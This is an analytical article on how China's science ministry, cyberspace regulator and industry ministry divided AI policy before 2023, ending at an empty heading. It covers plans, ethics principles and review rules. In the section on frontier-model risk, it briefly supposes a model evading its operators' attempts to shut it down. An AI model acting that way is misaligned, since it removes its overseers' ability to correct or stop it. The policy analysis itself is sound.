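# How China's science ministry, cyberspace regulator and industry ministry divided AI policy before 2023

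## What the three agencies were responsible for

Before 2023, three national agencies were responsible for most of China's policy on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) planned and funded research and wrote most of the early guidance on AI ethics. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controlled online content and wrote binding rules for the algorithms that select and generate it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handled industrial policy, telecommunications and technical standards.

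The binding rules that came out of this arrangement dealt mainly with what algorithms showed people online and did little to address severe harm from the most capable general models. One possible reason is the division of duties, since officials whose job is to watch online opinion will tend to see AI as a threat to social stability. The record also fits other explanations, such as that these models were still few and new. The explanation based on duties depends on what each agency was responsible for, and official descriptions of this are patchier than a neat three-way split suggests.

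### The Party, the State Council and the ministries

China has two hierarchies, the Chinese Communist Party and the government, which overlap at many points and are usually called the "party-state" when taken together. The Party's central body is the Central Committee, but in practice the 24-member Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee rank above it (Asia Society, 2023). The government's central body is the State Council, a cabinet under the premier, and the ministries are its departments.

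The Party ranks above the government. The Central Committee's 2018 *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies*, translated in 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is based on Party leadership over "all areas of endeavor in every part of the country". It favours merging Party and government offices that do similar work. The cyberspace regulator is one result of this approach.

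Below the top leadership, ministries have overlapping official duties and powers, and they compete to have their proposals adopted. It is often unclear which ministry should handle a new problem, such as deepfakes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), online face-swap videos drew public attention, and concern about them then moved through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020. Regulators took stopgap measures for particular uses while asking policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to study different ways of regulating. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) described three approaches to governing AI that different parts of the bureaucracy were pursuing at the same time.

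Competition of this kind can also stall regulation. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Kuo in *In a League of Its Own* that the cyberspace regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, fought over data protection for years, so few regulations passed. The problem had been worse earlier, when some fifteen Party and state authorities shared responsibility for the internet, according to Alsabah's *Information control 2.0* (2016). Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, compared that arrangement to a sea ruled by nine dragons.

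### Binding rules, guidance and shared signatures

Chinese policy documents differ a good deal in legal force, but English-language coverage often calls all of them "regulations". Laws, which the national legislature passes, rank highest. Administrative regulations from the State Council come next, followed by departmental rules, which a single agency can issue in its own field. All three are binding, and agencies can punish people and companies that break them. Under the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue for a grave breach.

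Agencies also issue opinions and notices, which Chinese lawyers class as "regulatory documents". DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, explains in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) that these documents are not legally enforceable when an administrative agency issues them. Development plans and ethical principles also count as guidance, because they state goals or values without penalties of their own. Guidance can still matter to a laboratory whose next grant comes from the ministry that wrote it. Many technical standards are voluntary, but a law can make compliance with a particular standard compulsory.

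When agencies issue a document together, the lead author's name normally comes first. The others are co-signatories and share in enforcing the document. In August 2021, the cyberspace regulator and four co-signatories, including the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, issued a rule on data from cars. A signature is good evidence that a ministry accepted the text and had some claim to the subject, but it offers little evidence of who wrote which clause, because agencies mostly negotiate drafts in private.

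### The science ministry

The Ministry of Science and Technology published a list of seventeen duties. The list still includes recruiting foreign experts and promoting rural development through science, both of which the ministry lost in the 2023 reorganisation, so it describes the ministry's duties before that change.

The science ministry mostly handled planning and funding. It drew up national plans for basic research, ran the system for allocating and evaluating government research funds, and led the building of national laboratories. It oversaw the National Natural Science Foundation, which distributes more than US$5 billion a year, according to Asia Society. It also coordinated research on "cutting-edge frontier technologies" and "disruptive technologies". Here both phrases refer to technologies China should develop sooner, and neither implies danger.

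Neither artificial intelligence nor ethics appears in the seventeen items. The nearest thing to ethics is a duty to promote research integrity, which usually means preventing fraud and plagiarism. The ministry's work on AI ethics therefore had to rest on its general responsibility for research policy, or on the catch-all item for other tasks from the Central Committee and the State Council. The work had some institutional support in the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, an expert group that the leadership set up in 2019–2020 to strengthen professional norms and oversight in science. Asia Society calls the committee "enigmatic".

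The ministry lacked power over companies. Its list of duties does not mention fining firms or taking products off the market. Under the final item, the ministry was to cut the number of matters needing its approval and leave the management of individual research projects to specialised agencies, which suggests less control, if anything. A privately funded company training a large model would have had few dealings with the ministry.

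The science ministry also did not have the strongest political backing. In August 2018 the State Council renamed the group that coordinated science policy among ministries, and *China establishes national sci-tech leading group* (Gao, 2018) reported that Premier Li Keqiang would head it. Xi Jinping, who outranked Li, chaired the corresponding body for the internet.

### The industry ministry

The *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022), available in English from CSET, opens with a statement of the industry ministry's duties. The fifteen duties range from satellite orbits and the radio spectrum to pharmaceuticals and weapons production. AI is not named among them either, but they include promoting the software industry and "emerging industries", and AI companies fall under both.

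Three of its powers bore more directly on AI. The ministry wrote technical specifications and standards for industry. It supervised the market for telecommunications and information services, including which firms could enter it. It also organised security assessments of new technologies and lines of business in telecommunications and the internet. This last power could in principle have justified testing an AI model before release. The ministry could also issue binding rules.

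Still, the industry ministry had been losing responsibilities to the cyberspace regulator. The budget document cites a 2015 notice that transferred the work of coordinating the security of online information and promoting "informatization", the Chinese term for spreading digital technology through the economy and government. Two of the ministry's bureaus had already moved to the regulator in 2014, according to DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, an analysis of the March 2018 reorganization. In that reorganization, the ministry also gave up a technical centre that develops tools for the "Great Firewall", China's internet censorship system. It kept responsibility for telecommunications infrastructure and industrial standards.

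The industry ministry also had a research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which Asia Society describes as influential on standards, technical trials and emerging technologies. CAICT had engineers who could examine products, and companies were used to bringing products to it. The ministry's first duty was to help industry grow, and its staff were best placed to find faults that make products unreliable or networks insecure.

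### The cyberspace regulator

Chinese administrative agencies typically publish *sanding* ("three determinations") provisions, which fix an agency's main duties, structure and staffing. The cyberspace regulator has not published any, and DigiChina also found no published organisation chart, annual budget or annual rulemaking plan. Outsiders have to reconstruct its remit from the documents that created it and the laws that mention it.

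The cyberspace regulator began inside the propaganda system. In May 2011 the State Council set up a State Internet Information Office within its own Information Office, which was the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. The new body had no separate staff. According to SHINE, employees of the Information Office worked for both, and China Daily (2011) reported that Wang Chen directed both. The new body's announced duties included managing the government's online publicity, guiding the development of online games and video, and investigating and punishing websites that broke the law.

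In February 2014 Xi chaired the first meeting of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity and informatization, and the internet office merged with the group's staff office. The State Council gave the reorganised body its main power in August, when a one-sentence notice put it in charge of managing online content nationwide and of enforcement (DigiChina, *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2014). The body kept its Chinese name, but its official English name became the Cyberspace Administration of China, which sounds much more technical.

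The cyberspace regulator was not an obvious choice to handle AI policy. For some time it was less technical than its name suggested. When Alsabah examined its job advertisements in 2016, it was looking mainly for people with at least two years of experience in propaganda work. It did little on artificial intelligence, big data and robotics beyond posting reports on its website, and the industry ministry ran industrial policy for digital technology.

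The Cybersecurity Law, passed in November 2016 and in effect from June 2017, widened the cyberspace regulator's remit. Under Article 8, as worded in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018), the regulator plans and coordinates cybersecurity work across the government, while the telecommunications and police authorities keep their own duties. The regulator also organises national security reviews when operators of critical infrastructure buy network products that might affect national security, and helps set the terms on which those operators may send important data abroad. According to DigiChina, the regulator's "intense rivalries" with the industry ministry and the police delayed the detailed rules the law needed. The legislature has since amended the law, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* translates the 2025 version.

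The reorganisation of March 2018 was partly an attempt to settle those fights. The Central Committee made Xi's leading group permanent as the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the State Council confirmed that the regulator belonged directly under the Central Committee as "a single institution with two nameplates". The regulator is the commission's office when it acts as a Party body and the Cyberspace Administration of China when it acts as a state body. The same people appear to work under both names, but the regulator does not publish enough to be sure. In 2022 its website listed its director, Zhuang Rongwen, first as a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department and only third as director of the regulator.

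This dual status gives the regulator more political weight in AI policy but also creates legal uncertainty. Running the commission's office gives it more clout than an ordinary ministry and, as Creemers put it to Kuo, a direct line to the top leadership. Since 2017 the regulator has issued what it calls departmental rules, normally after a period for public comment, as a ministry would. But departmental rules are a type of document that belongs to State Council agencies, and the regulator is not formally one. Courts have not settled the matter. In 2019 a judge in Harbin held that the city's branch was not an administrative organ that people could sue, but in 2020 the Shanghai branch appeared as a defendant, apparently without objecting.

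Two more laws followed in 2021. The legislature adopted the Data Security Law on 10 June, according to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The law left most data to the ministry in charge of each sector, including industry, telecommunications and technology. The regulator coordinates the security of online data, under Article 6 in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). The Personal Information Protection Law, in force from 1 November, gave the regulator a similar coordinating role over privacy. Under Article 62 in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the regulator also coordinates special rules for new technologies such as facial recognition and artificial intelligence. The regulator had no published list of duties, but this law mentioned AI in describing its role, which neither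 ministry's list did. The provision covers AI only as something that handles personal information.

The cyberspace regulator gained wider authority over AI by extending its oldest power, control of online content. Creemers told Kuo that the regulator had interpreted this power to include AI's recommendation of content and, later, its generation of content.

### How far the regulator could stretch: DiDi

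The case of DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, shows that a gap in the legal text might do little to restrain the regulator. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in its New York listing, the regulator opened its first cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. It soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. At the time, DigiChina notes, a company did not need Chinese government approval to list in the United States, and the review procedure covered purchases of network products and services. Eight days into the review, the regulator published a draft amendment that would extend the procedure to foreign listings. It issued the draft alone, although it had issued the original measures jointly with other agencies.

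The review lasted more than a year, far beyond the time limits in the regulator's procedure. It ended with a fine of US$1.2 billion for breaches of the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, two of which had not yet come into force when the review began. The regulator withheld the full decision on grounds of national security.

DiDi may have gone ahead with the listing after officials asked it to wait, and DigiChina suspects that politics mattered more than data security. The regulator was also acting in line with a recent Party policy that called for closer scrutiny of cross-border data. Although the case had nothing to do with AI, it suggests that a missing clause constrained this agency less than it did either ministry, provided the leadership cared about the problem.

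### One word for safety and security

The common Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose between them from context. The word appears in both senses in the industry ministry's list of duties. One duty concerns "safe production", which means preventing accidents at work, and another concerns "information security", which means protecting networks and data.

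The word *anquan* has a broader meaning in the cyberspace regulator's field. Alsabah argues that for Chinese leaders, cybersecurity means above all "averting hazards to political stability that originate in cyberspace". The Cybersecurity Law partly supports this reading. Article 12 forbids using the internet to incite separatism or spread false information that disrupts the social order, as well as activity that endangers networks. But the law also contains ordinary technical requirements, such as protecting against viruses and keeping network logs for at least six months, so *anquan* is not always a euphemism for censorship.

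A call for AI *anquan* might refer to a system that does not malfunction, one that hackers cannot break into, or one that will not produce politically dangerous text. Counting how often the word occurs in a policy document therefore reveals very little about what its drafters feared. The surrounding clauses and the penalties attached to them are better evidence.

### Frontier-model risk before the phrase existed

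Frontier-model risk is the danger of severe harm from the most capable general AI models. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, such as a model evading its operators' attempts to shut it down.

The phrase became common only in 2023, in both English and Chinese, so its absence from earlier Chinese documents proves nothing. A fairer test is whether any agency's duties covered the underlying concern, whatever officials called it.

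No agency had that concern as an explicit duty, but each had wording that could have covered it. The science ministry could have attached conditions to research funding, at least for laboratories that depended on public money. The industry ministry's security assessments of new technologies came closest on paper. The cyberspace regulator had its national security reviews, and it had shown in the DiDi case that it was willing to act first and amend the procedure afterwards. No agency's remit ruled the subject out, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that the division of duties explains the gap.

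The remits probably mattered more for which problems each agency heard about. The cyberspace regulator had a complaint centre for "unlawful and inappropriate content", offices that followed online news and commentary, and staff it had recruited for propaganda work. A scandal on social media would reach it within hours. Neither ministry's list of duties includes a comparable channel for reports that a model had behaved dangerously in a laboratory, and before 2023 there were few public scandals of that sort.

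| Agency | Legal standing | AI duties before 2023 | Instruments | Harms it was equipped to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science ministry (MOST) | Department of the State Council, with a published list of duties | Research plans and funding; ethics guidance under its general duties | Plans, grants, evaluations, ethical principles | Research misconduct, ethical lapses in research, wasted funds, technological lag |
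| Cyberspace regulator (CAC) | Party body under the Central Committee that also acts as a state regulator; no published list of duties | Algorithms that recommend or generate online content; coordination of privacy rules for AI | Binding rules, security reviews, fines, removal of apps | Banned or destabilising content, abuse of personal data, sensitive data leaving China |
| Industry ministry (MIIT), with CAICT | Department of the State Council, with a published list of duties | Growth of the AI industry; technical standards and testing | Industrial plans, standards, market access, security assessments, some binding rules | Unreliable products, insecure networks, data leaks, industrial accidents |

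## The 2017 national AI plan and the division of development work

In May 2016, four agencies jointly issued one of China's earliest national plans for the AI industry. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) lists them as the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main economic planning agency; the science ministry; the industry ministry; and the cyberspace regulator. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, names the Party's leading group on cyberspace instead of the regulator. The regulator was then that group's staff office, so the two names refer to much the same people. The NDRC came first in the list, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, credit it alone with the plan.

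The plan belonged to "Internet Plus", a government campaign to bring internet technology into older industries. Its main goal, according to CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, was an AI market worth around 100 billion yuan (roughly US$15 billion) by 2018. Most of its nine groups of projects concerned products such as smart homes, cars, drones, wearables and robots. The drafters wanted technical standards for cybersecurity and privacy but included no section on ethics or legislation. The plan also contained nothing about controlling online content, although the cyberspace regulator had signed it.

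### How the science ministry took the lead

Fourteen months later, the science ministry had taken the lead. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) traces the change partly to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol at least a decade earlier than experts had expected. Chinese companies had already been asking for a national effort. In 2015 Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposed a "China Brain" plan of heavy state investment in AI, and the later national plan resembled it.

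In July 2016 a group of senior scientists and engineers proposed a national AI research programme, and the leadership quickly agreed. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, gave this account at a briefing by the State Council Information Office (2017) on 21 July 2017, the day after the government published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. He said the science ministry, the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had drafted the plan with other bodies, under Vice Premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts, some from companies, took part. The Politburo Standing Committee and the State Council then approved the text. He did not name the industry ministry or the cyberspace regulator as drafters, although either may have been among the "other bodies".

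Li Meng had an obvious interest in putting the science ministry first, but outside analysts reached much the same view. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, thought the plan was "clearly driven by" a ministry whose influence was waning. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, more cautiously calls the ministry "likely the lead author" and definitely the lead implementer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing's AI Strategy* suggests that the ministry wanted to win back influence over high technology from other ministries and from experts in the two national academies. It can have regained only part of that influence, since one of those academies helped write the plan.

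The State Council put a new implementation office for the plan inside the science ministry. Overall coordination went to a higher body, a leading group on science and technology reform. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the same arrangements covered the promotion of AI laws and regulations. Creemers and colleagues describe this leading group as a sometime competitor of the cybersecurity group above the cyberspace regulator. The leadership had formally steered AI legislation towards the science bureaucracy in 2017, but the cyberspace regulator went on to write the main binding rules.

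### The coordinating office

The office began work at a meeting on 15 November 2017. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* counts representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. Triolo and Goodrich count the science ministry plus 15 others, and date the State Council's decision to September. The science ministry, the NDRC and the industry ministry took the lead, according to The Diplomat. Two departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, also joined, as did the Party office that promotes technology sharing between civilian industry and the military. None of these accounts lists every member or names the cyberspace regulator as one.

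In February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich expected the regulator to have less influence than the other three agencies over the industry's growth. They thought it would concentrate on law, standards and data, including privacy and transfers of data abroad. Their forecast held up fairly well, but they did not anticipate how much of the regulator's AI work would concern online content.

The science ministry was weaker than its leadership of the office suggests. Triolo and Goodrich describe it as relatively small, and they consider the NDRC equally influential because it could hand out subsidies quickly. In October 2017 the NDRC announced its own AI programme, with money for chips, cloud services and open-source platforms. The science ministry's programme relied on outside money. In its 2020 guide for applicants, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, the ministry offered 560 million yuan (about US$80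 million) for 22 research tasks. In two of the four fields, applicants had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan of state money.

The ministry also set up a committee of 27 advisers under Pan Yunhe, a member of the Academy of Engineering. Seventeen of the 27 belonged to one of the national academies and five came from companies. Triolo and Goodrich list the advisers' specialities, which range from robotics and machine vision to farming and immunology. One adviser worked on cybersecurity, but none was listed as a specialist in ethics or the safety of AI systems. The committee may not have mattered much, since Murphy found Chinese press reports of only one later event that all its members attended.

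### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the Chinese original of the plan, opens with a notice asking provincial governments and ministries to carry it out. The plan is non-binding guidance and sets goals for three dates.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
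| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI *anquan* (safety or security) |
| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

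The 2017 plan scheduled rules for AI to follow the industry's growth. Officials wanted core AI businesses to be worth 150 billion yuan (about US$22 billion) by 2020, but set a target of 2025 for being able to assess and control the technology. They gave priority to safety legislation for self-driving vehicles and service robots because both were already close to practical use. The plan does not specify which ministry should write which law.

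### Safety, control and social stability in the plan

The 2017 plan discusses risk at much greater length than its predecessor. The drafters warned of job losses, invasions of privacy and problems for existing law, and wanted to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". They gave priority to employment in the near term and to social ethics in the long term.

The plan presents AI as a possible threat to social stability, but also as a tool officials could use to protect it, by detecting "group cognition and psychological changes" and acting early. AI would play an "irreplaceable role" in this work, according to the plan. The text came mainly from the science bureaucracy, years before the cyberspace regulator wrote its rules for algorithms. The top leadership had also approved it, so the concern with stability can't have come only from the regulator's habits.

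One section of the plan covers a system for supervising AI *anquan*, which DigiChina translates as "security". That word is too narrow for some of the section's concerns, which include employment and ethics as well as state secrets and hacking. The plan calls for supervising algorithms from design to use. It also calls for a shared testing platform and for evaluating a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand its decisions). Regulators could have applied these measures to a dangerous general model, although no passage mentions one.

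Two passages in the plan come close to discussing highly capable systems. The first sets a research goal of combining human and machine into a system whose learning and reasoning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The plan presents this as a breakthrough to pursue, without any warning. The second calls for international research on "robot alienation", which the plan does not define but which may mean machines turning against the purposes of the people who built them.

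Li Meng's briefing helps to explain why the plan contained so little on strong AI. The vice minister distinguished the plan's "new generation" of AI from strong AI, which would come very close to human intelligence, and from a later superintelligence. Strong AI would need breakthroughs in brain science, and Li gave the common international estimate of around 2050. When a journalist asked about the dispute over a driverless Baidu car on a Beijing ring road, Li answered that AI's effects on the economy and society were, on the whole, controllable. Officials who thought strong AI was three decades away had little reason to write rules for it in 2017, whatever their ministry's remit, so timing explains the gap in this plan better than the division of duties does.

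An interviewee told the China Media Project that the science ministry was the only part of the government to refer to loss of human control over AI before the rise of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The concern appears in the ministry's later ethics documents. The ministry also began funding general AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) notes that the ministry and the Beijing city government backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020.

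### The industry ministry's product targets

In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own action plan for 2018 to 2020. Lu Chuncong, an official at CAICT, said in China Daily's *Key AI guidelines unveiled* (2017) that the July plan concentrated on technological breakthroughs, while the new one was more about how the AI industry should be laid out.

Many of the goals in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) are specific enough to check. By 2020, facial recognition systems were to identify people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex, moving scenes. Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96% across different settings, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85%. The best medical imaging systems were to miss fewer than 1% of cases of common diseases and raise false alarms in fewer than 5%. Other targets covered chip speed (128 trillion calculations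 per second), factory operating costs (down by 20%) and the share of televisions that were "smart".

In this plan, safety mostly meant that products worked and that attackers could not break into them. The ministry wanted evaluations of reliability and safety, shared databases of vulnerabilities and, by 2020, a pilot platform for third-party testing. It treated facial recognition as a product to improve for customers in security and finance, and privacy as a subject for technical standards.

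The science ministry was responsible for research and the industry ministry for industrial use, but their work overlapped. The science ministry had picked four companies to build national AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Cars, medical imaging and speech were also product categories in the industry ministry's plan. The NDRC announced an industry alliance of more than 200 companies, with the industry ministry and CAICT among its leaders. Triolo and Goodrich report that all four agencies from the 2016 plan were to oversee it. Zeng, drawing on Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), describes the same four agencies as fighting for control of AI policy.

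### Local governments and companies

Zeng argues that none of these agencies drove the development of AI, and that Beijing turned what provinces and companies were already doing into national policy. Fourteen provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its own. Many then relabelled their existing plans as a response to the national one, which helped them win central support.

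The provinces' targets are good evidence that nobody in Beijing was dividing up the work. Eleven provincial-level governments published goals for their core AI industries in 2020, which Zeng totals at 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national target. One widely cited estimate put the country's core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. Local governments competed for the same companies and engineers with tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies, and some firms labeled ordinary products as AI to collect the money.

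Companies had also started early. Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013, four years before the national plan. Triolo and Goodrich concluded that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. Creemers and colleagues doubted that state scientists could lead the field when companies held the data and could pay more for talent. Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with little about how to reach its goals apart from spending money.

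The count of early provincial plans is less convincing than the sums. Zeng's main example, from Guangdong, is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing", and the State Council had already issued Made in China 2025, its programme for advanced manufacturing, in May 2015. Some provinces may have been following Beijing's earlier industrial policies rather than acting before Beijing did. However, Zeng traces the first local plans to 2009, and the science ministry later relied on local governments too. Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020) reported that from 2019 the ministry set up pilot zones in which cities ran demonstrations, policy trials and "social experiments". The Carnegie Endowment calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" and lists the science ministry as the key agency and local AI policies among the key events. That seems about right. The ministry chose many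 of the themes, but provinces and companies decided most of what to build.

Incentives may also explain why severe risks got little attention. Provincial leaders wanted growth and companies wanted customers, so the people closest to the technology had little to gain from looking for dangers that had not yet appeared.

### Xi's 2018 call for controllable AI

At a Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to assess and prevent potential risks and to ensure that AI was "safe, reliable and controllable", terms the State Council had used a year earlier. The session was mostly about development. According to Johnson, the session put the 2017 plan into operation and defined frontier breakthroughs as a lever of national power.

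Xi did not assign the task to a particular ministry or define any of the three words. "Controllable" was especially ambiguous. It could mean that people could stop a machine, or that the state could manage its effects on society. In Chinese technology policy, it often meant that China did not depend on foreign suppliers. In a passage quoted by Zeng, Xi also said he wanted core AI technologies "firmly in our own hands".

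This was a normal way to govern. Sheehan writes that the bodies above the ministries give political direction and approval but usually stay out of the details of regulation. Zeng adds that leaders keep slogans vague so that those below can adapt them to their own circumstances. Each of the three agencies could answer Xi's call with the instruments it already had. An agency could have cited Xi's words to justify either restricting highly capable models or having rumours removed from a news feed.

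## The science ministry's ethics principles and review committees

The science ministry responded to the call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI mainly with ethics guidance. Between 2019 and 2021, an expert committee under the ministry wrote two sets of AI principles, neither of which carried penalties for ignoring it. In the same period, the ministry drafted a wider policy on research ethics that the Party and the State Council later issued in their own names. Both sets of AI principles briefly address longer-term risk. One calls for research on more advanced AI, and the other says AI must stay under human control.

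| Document | Author | Legal force | Intended readers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | Expert committee under the science ministry's AI office | Guidance, without penalties | Everyone involved in developing AI | Follow eight broad principles |
| Draft Guiding Opinions on research ethics, July 2021 | A department of the science ministry | None (draft for comment) | Universities, laboratories, hospitals, companies and the officials who supervise them | Set up ethics review committees; get approval for high-risk work on people or animals |
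| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | The same expert committee | Guidance, without penalties | People and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI | Meet six basic and 18 specific requirements, including self-review |
| Opinions on research ethics, March 2022 | General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | High-level guidance; penalties depend on other laws and on funders | The same as the July 2021 draft | Set up committees; get approval for all work on people or animals; register high-risk projects |

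### The eight principles of 2019

The office that ran the 2017 plan set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee to work on AI's legal, ethical and social problems. Writing a set of principles was one of the committee's priorities for 2019. It asked for suggestions online, consulted experts and published the Chinese text on 17 June, a few weeks after research institutes and companies in Beijing had issued the Beijing AI Principles.

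The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Zhang (2019) presented them in *New principles in place for future AI growth* as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. They mostly concern ordinary harms. For instance, developers should remove bias from data and algorithms, and people should be able to withdraw permission to use their data.

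The fifth principle uses the word *anquan*, which DigiChina translates as "safety/security" to keep both meanings. The surrounding sentences cover transparency, robustness and resistance to interference, and nothing in the principle concerns online content. The committee therefore probably meant that systems should work as intended and be hard to attack.

The passage on longer-range risk comes at the end, under agile governance, which means adjusting rules as the technology changes and problems appear. The committee calls for continued research into the potential risks of "more advanced AI of the future" (未来更高级人工智能), to make sure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity.

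The English versions are slightly less clear about this. DigiChina's has "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which could describe products released the following year, and ends with benefit to "society", where the Chinese has 人类 (humanity). *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019), an English version on a China Daily website, is closer to the Chinese on the first point, with "higher level of AI in the future", but has "human society" for the second. The Chinese sentence is about systems that did not yet exist and about people in general, so it is hard to read as a remark about social stability.

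The committee wrote only one sentence about the risks, without describing them, saying who should study them or setting a point at which developers should stop. The sentence could apply to unemployment as well as to losing control of a machine. But the committee wanted the research to start before the systems arrived, which is more than Li Meng had asked for in 2017.

### Human control in the 2021 norms

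On 25 September 2021 the same committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which turn the principles into more detailed requirements. They cover AI management, research and development, supply, and use. "Management" includes making policy and allocating resources, so the norms apply to officials too. Under Article 7, they should not infringe people's rights by using their powers improperly.

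Article 3 gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time and to halt an AI system at any time. It also requires that AI always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates "halt" as "terminate", but the Chinese verb, 中止, usually means to suspend something partway through. Legal Chinese has a different word for ending something permanently.

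Much of this reads like consumer protection. A customer exercises the first two rights by opting out of a chatbot, but those rights would do little about a system that someone else was running. The final requirement is much broader because it applies to all AI activities without exception.

Other articles could have helped put it into practice. Those who manage AI should study and monitor potential risks and set up early warnings (Article 8). Developers should make systems more controllable and gradually make them verifiable and predictable (Article 12). Suppliers should prepare for emergencies and be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in a system (Article 17). With technical standards and an inspector, these articles might have become a basic programme for managing frontier-model risk.

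I doubt that was the drafters' main purpose, though.

Article 1 names bias, discrimination, and leaks of private information as the problems to avoid, and the notice published with the norms lists similar concerns. Under Article 3, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks.

The norms had no enforcement mechanism. Article 10 calls for developers to review their own work, and Article 24 encourages companies, universities and government departments to write more specific rules. CSET notes that the norms mention no punishments. Sheehan considered the science ministry's approach the lightest of the three then taking shape, and thought its reliance on self-supervision was at odds with the government's growing intervention in technology companies.

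These passages give some support to the idea that an agency's duties shape what it notices. Experts with no responsibility for online content looked further ahead than the content regulator did. But even with few of the regulator's political worries to distract them, they gave advanced AI very little space, probably largely because they lacked dangerous systems to study in 2019 and 2021.

### From the ministry's draft to the Party's opinions

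The science ministry was meanwhile working on a policy covering all of science and technology. Its department for research supervision published a draft on 28 July 2021, which CSET translated as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The draft singled out life sciences, medicine and AI as fields that needed ethics rules and review committees.

The General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022. According to a translators' note in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), the change of title from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions" made the document less authoritative. Even so, the two offices' signatures gave it far more political weight than anything the ministry could issue alone. The ministry may have expected those signatures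 from the start, since its draft instructed Party committees and governments at every level, which a ministry department could hardly do in its own name.

The final opinions required a committee's approval for all work involving people or laboratory animals, whereas the draft had required it only for work posing high ethical risks to them. The final opinions also required organisations to register high-risk projects and called for outside experts to check the reviews of those projects.

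The final opinions set milder penalties than the draft. The draft allowed officials to ban an offender permanently from government-funded research, or even from the field concerned. The final opinions kept only a temporary ban on government-funded work.

Under the opinions, the science ministry ran the secretariat of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee day to day. Local governments and the ministries in charge of each industry were responsible for supervision, so the science ministry coordinated a system that other agencies would mostly have to enforce.

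The opinions omit both the call to study more advanced AI and the requirement of human control. Under them, organisations should track emerging technologies and avoid endangering "societal security, public security, and biological and ecological security", which is broad enough to include a dangerous AI model. The most explicit language on longer-term risk appeared only in the expert committee's documents, which had the least political backing.

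### How an ethics review committee works

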